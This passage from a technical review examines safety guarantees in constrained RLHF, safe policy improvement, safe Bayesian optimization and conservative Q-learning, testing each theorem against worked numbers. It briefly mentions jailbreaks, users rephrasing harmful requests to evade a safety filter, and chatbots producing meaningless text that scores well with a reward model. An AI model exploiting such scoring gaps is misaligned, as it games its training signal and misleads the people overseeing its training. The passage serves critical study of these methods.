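Pandit and colleagues' cost model scores each response between 0 and 1. If the limit on the average score is 0.5, two responses that score 0.05 and 0.9 average 0.475, so training does not penalize the one that scored 0.9. The researchers acknowledge that their objective "enforces safety in expectation (not per-sample)", and argue that a limit on every response would make training brittle. In their introduction, however, they call guarantees for each instance essential against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

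The word "certifiable" is based on a theorem about the optimal solution of this objective. According to the theorem, if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the optimum exceeds the limit by at most ε. The best policy that stays within the limit incurs no penalty, so the optimum must gain at least as much extra reward over that policy as it loses in penalties. But the extra reward can be as large as 2R_max if rewards can be negative, so λ has to be at least 2R_max/ε rather than R_max/ε. For rewards between −10 and 10 and an excess of at most 0.01, λ has to be at least 2,000.

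Pandit and colleagues say that in practice they use a fixed, moderate λ without information about R_max. Their training, like all training of large networks, is not guaranteed to reach the optimum. The certificate therefore applies to the average score of an ideal solution, and the evidence that the chatbot they trained is safe comes from experiments.

### Testing the average before release

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the average but test it before they accept a model. Their method, HC-RLHF, follows the Seldonian framework, a design for learning algorithms in which the user states a condition and the highest acceptable probability δ of returning a result that breaks it. HC-RLHF proceeds as follows:

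1. It sets aside part of the prompts for a final test.
2. It trains a candidate model on the rest under a deliberately strict limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.
3. It generates responses to the reserved prompts and calculates an upper bound on the candidate's true average cost.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is at most zero, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found".

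The bound is the average cost in the test plus t · s/√m, where s is the standard deviation, m is the number of responses and t depends on δ. Suppose 4,000 responses have an average cost of −1 and a standard deviation of 16. For δ = 0.1, the bound is about −0.7, so the candidate passes. If the costs follow a bell curve, nearly half of its responses still have costs above zero.

Under the theorem, the probability that the algorithm returns a model with too high an average cost is at most δ. This probability is over the random data, and a run that ends in "No Solution Found" counts as safe. Suppose every candidate in 100 runs is bad, and the test rejects 95 of them. The failure rate is 5%, within a δ of 10%, but all five models that the algorithm returned are unsafe by its own definition. A user therefore can't conclude that a returned model has a 90% chance of being safe.

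The limit in HC-RLHF is hard to interpret because Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to make zero the boundary between safe and harmful responses. Subtracting 5 from every score would leave the comparisons and the training loss unchanged, but a language model with an average cost of 3 would then have an average of −2 and could pass the test. A guarantee that the average is below zero doesn't mean much if zero is not that boundary.

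The proof also assumes that the average in the test is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that people may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection, which would weaken the guarantee. In their experiment with δ = 0.1, none of 30 runs returned a model that exceeded the limit. This barely supports the claim that the failure rate is at most 10%, since 30 successes rule out rates above about 9.5% at 95% confidence. Every candidate model passed the test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject a bad one.

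### Giving unsafe responses no probability

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the constraint that Dai and colleagues gave up. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Compared with the starting model, DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other.

In SafeDPO's theory, every unsafe response has a reward of minus infinity, so the ideal policy gives unsafe responses a probability of exactly zero and ranks the safe ones by helpfulness. To approach this ideal, SafeDPO edits the preference pairs used for training. It keeps a pair if the preferred response is safe, swaps the two responses if only the other is safe, and drops the pair if both are unsafe. Kim and colleagues prove that training on the edited pairs has the same objective as training with the infinite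 penalty, assuming that the starting model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt.

This guarantee is the only one here that covers individual responses without depending on a cost model, because SafeDPO uses people's safety labels instead. But it describes the ideal policy, and the trained network can only approach zero probability for unsafe responses. The network also learns from a limited number of pairs. If both responses are unsafe in every pair for a prompt, SafeDPO drops that prompt from training, even though the starting model may be dangerous on such prompts.

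SafeDPO also adds a safety margin, which requires a larger gap between the probabilities of a safe and an unsafe response. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the ideal policy. *BSO* (2026) calls the margin a heuristic because it doesn't follow from the original objective. These statements are compatible because the ideal policy's gap is already infinite, so a finite margin doesn't affect it. A real training run stops at a finite gap, which the margin can widen. The theorem therefore can't explain why the margin would help in practice.

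Conference slides for *SafeDPO* report "Near-perfect safety (≈100%)" and add that the drawback of strict safety is conservativeness. The percentage is the share of test responses that an automatic judge accepted, which is different from the zero probability in the theorem.

### Between the average and the single response

Some of the 2026 methods fall between limiting average harm and limiting the harm of every response. In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) observe that a model can look safe on average while remaining relatively unsafe in a few categories of harm. They set a separate constraint for each category. Safe responses to questions about theft then can't offset harmful responses to questions about self-harm, although responses within a category can still offset each other.

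*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's full distribution of harm scores (costs) with a reference model's. Its method, RAD, aims for first-order stochastic dominance. Suppose we rank 100 responses from each model from least to most harmful. The new model dominates if its response at every rank scores no higher than the reference model's response at the same rank. Its average score is then no higher than the reference model's, and neither is its CVaR for any share of worst cases.

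RAD enforces a constraint much weaker than dominance. It adds up the improvements at the ranks where the new model is better and requires the total to reach a threshold κ, but it ignores the ranks where the new model is worse. Suppose every response from the reference model has a harm score of 0, while 90% of the new model's responses score −12 and the other 10% score 200. Averaged over all responses, the improvements come to 10.8, which satisfies the threshold of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used. Yet the average harm score has risen from 0 to 9.2, which an ordinary limit on the average would have ruled out.

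Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the sum does not certify dominance and that their risk guarantee holds only if "reverse violations vanish", meaning that the new model is no worse at any rank that counts. They say these violations typically approach zero near the end of training. In their tests on a model with three billion parameters, the cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe. RAD reached 97% when it gave weight only to the worst responses, but 92% when it weighted all ranks equally. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated the 97% version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%. The results varied between training runs by more than this difference.

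Another approach leaves the model unchanged and chooses more carefully among its responses. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate a suitable λ from a small set of prompts, then generate several responses to each new prompt and return the one with the highest R − λC. They describe this λ as the solution to the problem with a limit on expected cost, but that description fits an ideal policy, which choosing the best of N responses only approximates. With N = 1, λ has no effect because there is only one response. If all N responses are harmful, the method returns a harmful one. For a variant that steers the model word by word, Chittepu and colleagues claim only a "principled dual-calibrated heuristic".

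### What a low cost score leaves open

All these guarantees except SafeDPO's concern scores from a cost model. Dai and colleagues trained one for evaluation on the combined data from their three rounds, and it correctly classified 85.83% of test responses as safe or unsafe. Training a language model with a cost model can make classification errors more common, because training favors responses with high rewards and low costs, and a harmful response that the cost model wrongly scores as safe may have both. Peng and colleagues rescaled the reward and cost terms partly to stop their models from producing meaningless text that scores well.

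They also used the same cost model for training and for the 96.08% in their results, so that figure measures how well RePO met its training target. RePO's models were also the safest in the GPT-4o evaluation, which supports the method. But for the other two versions of Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF had more responses classified as safe than SACPO did under the cost model and fewer under GPT-4o, although the difference in prompts may explain some of this.

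Cost models can also be too strict, which teaches a chatbot to avoid harmless topics. Pandit and colleagues trace some of these errors to the comparisons used in training. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so training the model to rank one safe response as worse than another can push the worse one's score above zero. The researchers also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. One reply told a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith, and the model classified it as unsafe.

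Pandit and colleagues trained a replacement cost model on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, then compared it with the old one on 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF chatbot. The old model accepted 94 responses and the new one accepted 786, and human experts agreed with about 91% of each model's acceptances. The new model is far less likely to reject a harmless answer, but its acceptances are no more reliable. When they repeated the test with their own chatbot, the new model accepted 898 of 1,000 responses, and the experts judged 56 of those (about 6%) unsafe.

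## Methods called provably safe: false assumptions, replaced constants and loose bounds

The theorems behind safe training for language models mostly describe an ideal policy that real training only approaches. Researchers in two other areas work on problems small enough for a theorem to cover the algorithm they run, and they often call their methods provably safe. Safe policy improvement uses records of an old policy to find a better one. Safe Bayesian optimization tunes the settings of a machine or a medical treatment by trying them out. When other researchers examined well-known methods in these areas, they found a proof with a false assumption, code that did not use the constants in a theorem, and bounds that were true but too loose to rule anything out.

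### Safe compared with the old policy

Safe policy improvement works offline, using records of an existing policy's actions and their outcomes. This existing policy is called the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) describes the goal as a policy that, with high probability, performs at least as well as the baseline. The theorems usually allow a small loss, guaranteeing that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return (its expected total discounted reward) is at most ξ below the baseline's. The probability is over the random events in the records.

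"Safe" therefore describes how a new policy compares with a baseline, as it also does in research on conservative bandits. A policy can count as safe while doing as much harm as the baseline, like the pharmacy chatbot that gave as many dangerous doses as the old one. It can even do more harm if it earns enough reward elsewhere, because the guarantee is about expected return and doesn't separately limit harm.

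### How SPIBB works

The main danger is an action that the baseline rarely took. If three patients received an unusual dose and all three happened to do well, an algorithm that trusts the averages will prescribe that dose to everyone. SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes published in 2019, copies the baseline wherever the records are thin:

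1. It counts how often each action appears in each state.
2. If a pair of state and action appears at most N times, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline did.
3. It estimates the rewards and the probabilities of each next state from the records, and finds the best policy in this estimated model that respects step 2.

Suppose the baseline takes three actions in some state with probabilities of 50%, 48% and 2%, and the records contain 250, 240 and 8 examples of them. With N = 10, the rare action keeps its 2%. The new policy can give the other 98% to whichever of the two common actions looks better.

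Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, restate the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return from any state is at most ξ below the baseline's, where

ξ = (4 · V_max/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · ln(2 · S · A · 2^S/δ)).

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, γ is the discount factor and V_max is the largest possible expected return. One of the benchmarks that Scholl and colleagues used consists of random mazes with 50 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. The only reward is 1 for reaching the end, so every expected return lies between 0 and 1. They tried different thresholds and found that SPIBB performed best with N = 10. For δ = 0.05, the formula then gives

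- ln(2 · 50 · 4 · 2⁵⁰/0.05) ≈ 43.6
- √((2/10) · 43.6) ≈ 2.95
- ξ ≈ (4/0.05) · 2.95 ≈ 236.

The theorem guarantees that the new policy loses at most 236, but no policy in these mazes can lose more than 1. The bound is vacuous, meaning it is true but too loose to rule out any possible outcome.

The bound shrinks only with the square root of N. It rules out no possible loss until N reaches about 560,000 visits, and lowering the permitted loss to 0.1 requires a threshold of about 56 million. Changing the policy for all 200 state-action pairs in a maze with 50 positions would therefore require at least 11 billion recorded steps. Accepting less confidence hardly helps, since even δ = 1, or no confidence at all, gives a permitted loss of 228. Most of the logarithm comes from the term 2^S, because the proof must limit the error in the estimated probability of every possible set of next states.

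SPIBB may still work well with a threshold of 10. Copying the baseline where data are scarce is a sensible precaution, and experiments support it, but the theorem provides no further evidence at this threshold.

### The false assumption behind Soft-SPIBB

SPIBB either freezes an action's probability or lets the algorithm change it freely. Nadjahi and colleagues wanted to permit small changes to uncertain actions, so their Soft-SPIBB gives each state an error budget ε:

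Σ e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the actions, π is the new policy and π_b is the baseline. The error estimate e(s, a) shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. If two actions have error estimates of 0.5 and 0.3, moving 10% of the probability from one to the other uses 0.08 of the budget. TRPO and PPO also keep a new policy close to an old one, but they don't adjust the limit to the amount of data behind each action.

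The abstract describes Soft-SPIBB as "provably-safe", while the introduction mentions guarantees "under some assumptions". One of the two main theorems requires that, in every state, the new policy's actions look at least as good on average as the baseline's. Nadjahi and colleagues say that their algorithms meet this condition if stopped after one round of improvement. The theorem for the full algorithms instead assumes that uncertainty doesn't grow too fast. On average, the error estimate at the next step must be at most κ times the current one, for some constant κ below 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, κ must be below about 1.05.

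Scholl and colleagues refute this assumption with a simple example. One state has a single action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If there are four final states and the records contain 100 visits to the first state, each final state has about 25 visits. The error estimate is proportional to 1/√100 = 0.1 in the first state and 1/√25 = 0.2 in the final states, so it doubles in one step. With n final states, the average estimate grows by a factor of √n if the visits are split evenly, and by more if they aren't. The assumption fails whenever √n exceeds 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor, so two final states are enough to violate it when γ is above about 0.71. More records don't help, because the visits to the final states always add up to the visits to the first.

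The example refutes the assumption, but it doesn't show Soft-SPIBB doing harm, because each state offers only one action and the new policy can't differ from the baseline. Scholl and colleagues also tested whether the assumption holds in practice, on the random mazes that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. For discount factors above 0.6, which include the 0.95 used in the maze experiments, they found no combination of baseline policy and records for which the assumption held at every state-action pair.

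By then, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes had repeated the claim in a 2020 paper on estimated baselines, and Leurent had repeated it in a doctoral thesis on autonomous driving the same year, according to Scholl and colleagues. Laroche and Tachet des Combes had also co-written the original paper.

The corrected algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, again uses the condition of the other theorem and enforces it in every round. The new policy must look at least as good as the baseline in every state, judged by the average returns in the records. Nadjahi and colleagues had judged this with the estimated model, but Scholl and colleagues did not see how the statistical inequality behind the proof could apply to that estimate. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most ε · G_max/(1 − γ), where G_max is the largest possible return. This bound no longer contains the term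 2^S.

The new proof in turn requires the returns averaged for each pair to be independent. Returns that start at neighboring steps of one long trajectory share most of their rewards, so they are not independent. To meet this requirement, a user would have to collect many separate trajectories or leave out most of the data.

### How much data a useful bound needs

When Scholl and colleagues tuned all the methods for performance, they chose δ = 1 for every soft variant, including the corrected one, on both benchmarks. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, which is then zero. On the mazes they also chose ε = 2 for the corrected method, which permits a loss of 40 times the largest possible return. These settings may produce good policies, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that they will.

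Scholl and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with settings that make the bounds meaningful. In the Wet Chicken benchmark, a boater tries to stay as close as possible to a waterfall without going over it. The river has 25 positions, and the boater has five actions. The baseline policy scored 29.5. With ε = 0.01, the corrected method may score at most 8 points below the baseline, which guarantees a score of at least 21.5. The guarantee is weak because a boater who picks actions at random scores 20.7.

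The original SPIBB wasn't tested. For the same permitted loss and 95% confidence, its formula requires about 2.07 million visits per state-action pair. (Scholl and colleagues print 1,832,114, which is the result for δ = 0.95 instead of 0.05.) With any realistic amount of data, SPIBB would have returned the baseline.

The table gives the average score of the worst 1% of 10,000 runs. The tighter version of the corrected method also uses the variance of the returns. DUIPI is an older method that estimates the uncertainty of each action's value and avoids uncertain actions.

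| Recorded steps | Corrected method | Tighter version | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

With 5,000 steps, all three methods did about as well as the baseline. The corrected method needed a million steps to gain 2.6 points on a river with 25 positions, where the best possible score is 43.1. With that much data, DUIPI did much better and had a useful lower bound, but the bound assumes that the values follow a bell curve and ignores correlations between them. Scholl and colleagues set all the bounds to hold in at least 99% of runs. The bounds held in every run, which suggests that they are looser than necessary.

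### How SafeOpt decides what is safe to try

In safe Bayesian optimization, the learner tries out settings, and each trial can cause damage. For example, a doctor might adjust the current in a brain stimulator while keeping the patient's comfort from falling below a minimum score h. Comfort is an unknown function f of the current, every measurement contains some noise, and a setting x is safe if f(x) ≥ h. The best-known method for this problem is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in 2015. Researchers have since used it to tune brain stimulation, robots and other control systems.

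The method begins with at least one setting that the user knows to be safe. It models the unknown function with a Gaussian process, which gives a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting. The lower confidence bound is μ(x) − β · σ(x), where the factor β determines how cautious the method is. SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the function can change. If x is in the safe set, the method adds every setting x′ for which

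μ(x) − β · σ(x) − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

Suppose the minimum comfort score is 10, the lower bound on comfort at 2 milliamps is 13, and comfort changes by at most 2 points per milliamp. Every current within 1.5 milliamps of 2 is then safe to try. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, SafeOpt tests the one whose outcome is most uncertain. It then updates its model with the new measurement and repeats the process.

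If the lower bounds are correct everywhere and at every step, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting. The theorem ensures this with probability at least 1 − δ over the measurement noise. Its standard version sets

β = B + R · √(2 · (I + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R describes the size of the noise and I is the most information that the trials so far could have provided about the function. B is an upper bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is roughly a measure of how large and how wiggly the function is according to the chosen Gaussian process.

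### What happens when β is 2

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that all the implementations they know of replaced this formula with a rule of thumb, usually a fixed number such as 2, 3 or 4. The formula is hard to use because the information term is hard to calculate, B is unknown, and the resulting β is often so large that the safe set never grows. However, SafeOpt needs bounds that hold for all settings and all steps at once. The number 2 is familiar because two standard deviations on either side of the mean cover about 95% of a bell curve, but that figure applies to a single setting and assumes that the Gaussian process is the right model.

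Changing β removes the guarantee, and Fiedler and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, so the correct β is above 10. For each function, they created 10,000 sets of noisy measurements and calculated the interval with β = 2. On average, the true function was outside the interval at one or more points in 27% of the sets, although this share varied widely between functions.

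They also ran the algorithm itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. Final performance is how far the algorithm's best setting scores above the safety threshold, as a fraction of the greatest possible margin.

| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
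| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, norm bound of 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Valid formula, norm bound of 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, norm bound of 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The theorem covers each function separately, so the column for the worst function is the relevant one. With the norm bound set too low, a user whose machine behaved like the worst function would have had an unsafe trial in more than 13% of runs, even though the average across functions was 0.86%, below the chosen δ of 1%.

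### Two repairs

Fiedler and colleagues call the versions with a valid formula Real-β-SafeOpt. These versions replace the information term with one that can be computed from the settings tried so far, which restores the original guarantee. With the correct norm bound, no trials were unsafe, but nearly a third of the runs never got started.

This repair still depends on B, which nobody can check. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers cannot currently derive a reliable bound on the norm from what they usually know about a machine. Choosing a very high B can stop the algorithm from exploring, as the table shows, and without a way to estimate the norm nobody can tell which value is high enough. The known numerical methods for estimating the norm from measurements give lower limits, but safety requires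 an upper one.

Researchers still assume a known bound on the norm of the unknown function. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, study problems such as finding a drug dose that is effective without being too toxic. They use the realistic premise that toxicity usually rises with the dose. But their safety guarantee also requires such a bound for the toxicity function, which they list among their standard assumptions.

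LoSBO, the other repair by Fiedler and colleagues, removes the norm from the safety rule. It needs only the Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After measuring a value y at setting x, it adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if

y − E − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

The proof is that the true value at x is at least y − E, and the function can fall by at most L times the distance between x and x′, so the value at x′ is at least h. The proof doesn't use probability. β no longer affects safety, so users can set it to whatever makes the search efficient. LoSBO also had the best final performance in the table. It isn't guaranteed to explore well, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it can get stuck on unusual functions, though they saw no such case.

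LoSBO is safe only if L and E are correct. An engineer can at least understand both numbers, and may be able to derive L from physics or a detailed simulation. But a user can't safely estimate L by experiment, because those experiments would also have to be safe. In their tests, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which no real user could do. None of the trials was unsafe, which confirms the theorem but doesn't show how often users would choose a valid L. If the noise follows a bell curve, no finite E is valid.

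### Allowing some violations

By contrast, *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents a method, SAFE-BOCP, that assumes nothing about the shape of the safety function. In return, the user has to accept that some share α of the trials will be unsafe.

SAFE-BOCP keeps a tally that rises after each unsafe trial and falls slowly after safe ones. As the tally rises from 0 to 1, β grows from zero to infinity. When β is infinite, the safe set contains only the settings the user knew to be safe from the start, so no violation can occur until the tally falls. This works even if the model of the function is completely wrong, because the tally responds to actual violations.

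If α is 10%, five of 50 trials may be unsafe. This may be acceptable for a robot whose crashes do no damage. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a company tests new drugs on patients and wants to limit how many of the drugs cause side effects. A 10% limit would let one drug in ten cause them. The limit also doesn't restrict how severe a violation may be.

The theorem for noise-free measurements covers any α above zero, which is too broad. In 50 trials, an α of 1% permits half a violation, so one unsafe trial breaks the limit, and the algorithm's first trial can be unsafe. The proof works only if the limit is at least one violation plus an amount that depends on how fast the tally moves. The experiments meet this condition if the tally starts at zero.

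Noisy measurements don't show for certain which trials were unsafe, so the algorithm counts every measurement below a safety margin as a violation. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − δ over the noise. For 25 trials and δ = 0.1, the noise may exceed the margin at most 0.42% of the time, which requires a margin of about 2.6 standard deviations if the noise follows a bell curve. The user must know how often large errors occur or estimate it from samples of the noise. Because the method also requires a safe starting point, the guarantees that Zhang and colleagues call "assumption-free" are free of assumptions only about the safety function.

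In one experiment, the methods recommended films to ten people, and a recommendation counted as unsafe if the person rated the film below 4 out of 5. Nobody knows the norm of a person's taste in films, so Zhang and colleagues followed earlier work and set SafeOpt's bound to 3. SafeOpt is designed to avoid all violations but recommended some films with low ratings, while SAFE-BOCP kept violations within the chosen share. In a test on an artificial function, SafeOpt had the right model and norm bound and made no unsafe trials. It reached about 83% of the best possible value, compared with 84.5% for SAFE-BOCP with an α of 10%, so allowing violations may gain very little when SafeOpt's assumptions hold.

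### Three different failures

Soft-SPIBB failed because its theorem, which may follow from its assumption, relies on an assumption that is false even for simple problems. More data or better code can't fix this, so Scholl and colleagues had to change the algorithm and prove a new theorem. Readers can check for this kind of failure by testing the assumption on the smallest example they can think of, which in this case has three states.

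SafeOpt's theorem is sound, but hardly anyone has run the algorithm it covers, because the code uses different constants from the proof. A reader can find the difference by comparing the proof with the experiments. Putting the correct formula into the code is easy, but it doesn't restore the guarantee if the user has to guess the norm it requires, since a wrong guess makes one of the theorem's assumptions false.

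SPIBB's theorem is true and covers the algorithm at the threshold of 10 that worked best, but the bound is vacuous there. This failure is the easiest to miss because every statement in the proof is correct. Readers can detect it only by putting the numbers from the experiments into the formula, which takes a few lines. The failures can also occur together. The tuned version of Soft-SPIBB had both a false assumption and a confidence level of zero.

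One defence of such methods is that heuristic variants often perform best. Scholl and colleagues created Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which counts a change against the error budget only when it makes an uncertain action more likely. This variant has no safety guarantee, but on both benchmarks it had the best average in the SPIBB family and the best results in the worst 1% of runs. The original SPIBB methods, one of which has a proof, came last. SafeOpt with β = 2 likewise ended with better settings than the version with the correct norm bound. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that such rules of thumb have worked well on real machines.

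This is a good argument for using the heuristics, and 10,000 runs per method are better evidence about those benchmarks than a bound of 236. But the results depend on tuning that users with a real safety problem can't do. Scholl and colleagues chose each method's settings by searching for the best performance on benchmarks where they could calculate every policy's true score. A hospital with only its old records would have to try the candidate policies on patients to do the same.

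## What "conservative" means: lower bounds, performance floors and caution

Some researchers call a method conservative if its value estimates err on the low side, because overestimates can be dangerous. For example, a hospital that can't try candidate treatment policies on patients has to estimate from its records how well each would do, and an estimate that is too high could lead it to pick a harmful one. Other researchers use the word for a method that keeps performance above a floor while it learns, for a statistical bound that is wider than necessary, or for almost any objective that makes training more cautious. Meeting one of these definitions doesn't guarantee that a method meets the others.

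### Why untried actions look too good

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a Q-function, which estimates the total discounted reward an agent will collect if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. Training moves each estimate, called a Q-value, toward a target equal to the recorded reward plus the discount factor γ times the estimated value of the policy's next action. Training also shifts the policy toward the actions with the highest Q-values.

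Records contain only the old policy's actions, so the new policy's next action may be one that nobody tried, and its Q-value is then a guess. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 1, and the guesses have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 1. A policy that picks the action with the highest guess will get 1, but that guess will average about 2.5. The overestimate also enters the targets for earlier states, which spreads the error. An agent acting in the world could correct the guess by trying the action and receiving 1, but an agent that learns only from records can't.

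### The two penalties of Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, counter this with a penalty on the Q-values of actions that the policy favors. The first version of their method, CQL, minimizes

α · E_π[Q] + ½ · E_data[(Q − target)²],

where α is the penalty weight. For one action in one state, the two terms are α · π · Q and ½ · π_b · (Q − T)². Here π is the probability that the policy takes the action, π_b is the action's share of the records in that state, and T is the target. Setting the derivative to zero gives

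Q = T − α · π/π_b.

Every estimate is below its target, and the gap is largest for actions that the policy takes often but the records rarely contain. Kumar and colleagues prove a pointwise guarantee that, with a large enough α, the estimate is at most the true value for every action in every recorded state.

The version they use in practice also pushes the Q-values of recorded actions up. Its penalty is α · (E_π[Q] − E_data[Q]), and the solution becomes

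Q = T − α · (π/π_b − 1).

If the policy takes an action less often than the records do, π/π_b is below 1 and the estimate ends up above its target.

Suppose a state has two actions, each worth 1, and the episode ends after one step. The penalty weight is 0.5, and there are enough records for the targets to be exact.

| | Share of records | Share under the policy | True value | First penalty | Second penalty |
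|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common action | 80% | 20% | 1 | 0.875 | 1.375 |
| Rare action | 20% | 80% | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Average under the policy | | | 1 | −0.625 | −0.125 |

With the second penalty, CQL overestimates the common action by more than a third. The average under the policy is still below 1, because in a one-step problem the penalty lowers it by

α · Σ (π − π_b)²/π_b,

and a sum of squares is never negative. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, identify this sum as the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is 2.25 here, and 1 − 0.5 · 2.25 = −0.125.

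Bounding every action separately makes the estimate lower than it needs to be, because a policy's value depends only on the average over its own actions. The second penalty is meant to avoid this. Kumar and colleagues say in the abstract and next to the theorem that only the expected value under the policy is a lower bound. But their closing discussion mentions "lower bounds on the Q-function" without that qualification, and later papers have dropped it too. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) gives the second penalty and states that "the estimated Q-values are guaranteed to be pessimistic", which the estimate of 1.375 contradicts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) correctly explains that the theorem doesn't provide a lower bound for each action.

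The difference matters as soon as the policy changes. A policy that switches to the action with the higher estimate has an estimated value of 1.375 but a true value of 1. If CQL then recalculates the estimates for the new policy, the common action's estimate falls to 0.875, but the estimate for the rare action, which the policy no longer takes, rises to 1.5, so the rare action looks better again. Kumar and colleagues' theorem for the full algorithm therefore assumes that the policy changes slowly. Their experiments used a smaller step size for the policy than for the Q-function, which makes slow change more likely but doesn't prove that the theorem's condition holds.

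### When the lower bound holds

Real records are limited, so a target can be too high by chance, and the penalty has to outweigh that error. Suppose the error in the example could be as large as 1. The penalty lowers the policy's average by 2.25α, so α must be at least about 0.44. For a policy that takes the common action 75% of the time, close to its 80% share of the records, the penalty lowers the average by only about 0.016α, so α must be at least 64. If the policy takes each action exactly as often as the records do, the penalty vanishes and no α is large enough to offset the error. The estimate is then an average of recorded rewards, which is too high about half the time.

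The proof also assumes that the records for each state include every possible action, because the formula divides by zero for an action with no records. A robot arm that can apply any force within a range has infinitely many actions, so no set of records can meet this condition.

In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues set α to fixed values for video games and used an automatic rule to adjust it for simulated robots, rather than deriving it from the theorem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the aim of such adjustment as keeping the estimates conservative enough without making them "uselessly pessimistic". That is a sensible engineering goal, but it is different from meeting the theorem's threshold.

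A conservative estimate errs low when higher numbers are better and high when they are worse, as with costs. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), for example, presents a version of CQL for controlling industrial processes that estimates costs and errs high.

### Does the bound survive in deep networks?

Kumar and colleagues extended the theorem to linear models and to a simplified theory of neural networks, and left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. They also tested the bound on three datasets from a simulated one-legged robot. CQL's estimates were 43.2, 10.9 and 7.5 below the policy's actual return, and the first penalty's were 151.4, 22.9 and 156.7 below it. A common alternative, taking the lowest estimate from a group of 20 networks, was about 2,500 to 885,000 too high.

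This is strong evidence that CQL prevents the worst overestimates. But each figure is an average over many states, so it can't confirm the theorem, which applies to each recorded state separately.

Papers since 2024 have mostly criticized CQL for the opposite error, estimating values too low. *Rainbow-DemoRL* (2026), on training robots with the help of demonstrations, reports that CQL "tends to severely underestimate Q-values", which slows later training in the real environment because the estimates must first rise to the right scale. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add that CQL's performance is highly sensitive to α. Their method has a lower bound on the value of a mixture of the learned policy and the old one, but that bound too applies to an average over actions.

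The estimates are not always low, though. In *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025), CQL's average estimates were −0.39 and −1.13, both higher than the average recorded return of −1.36 that the paper compares them with. The paper still credits CQL with "conservatively lower-bounding the value estimates". This comparison can't confirm or disprove the bound, because the learned policy may be better than the recorded one. Testing the bound requires the learned policy's own return.

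*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves a high-probability guarantee for a form of CQL that can use approximate Q-functions. The proof assumes that the chosen family of functions contains the optimal Q-function, and that calculating targets from any member of the family gives another member. The guarantee applies to the exact minimum of the objective, which training a deep network may not reach.

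### A floor on performance while learning

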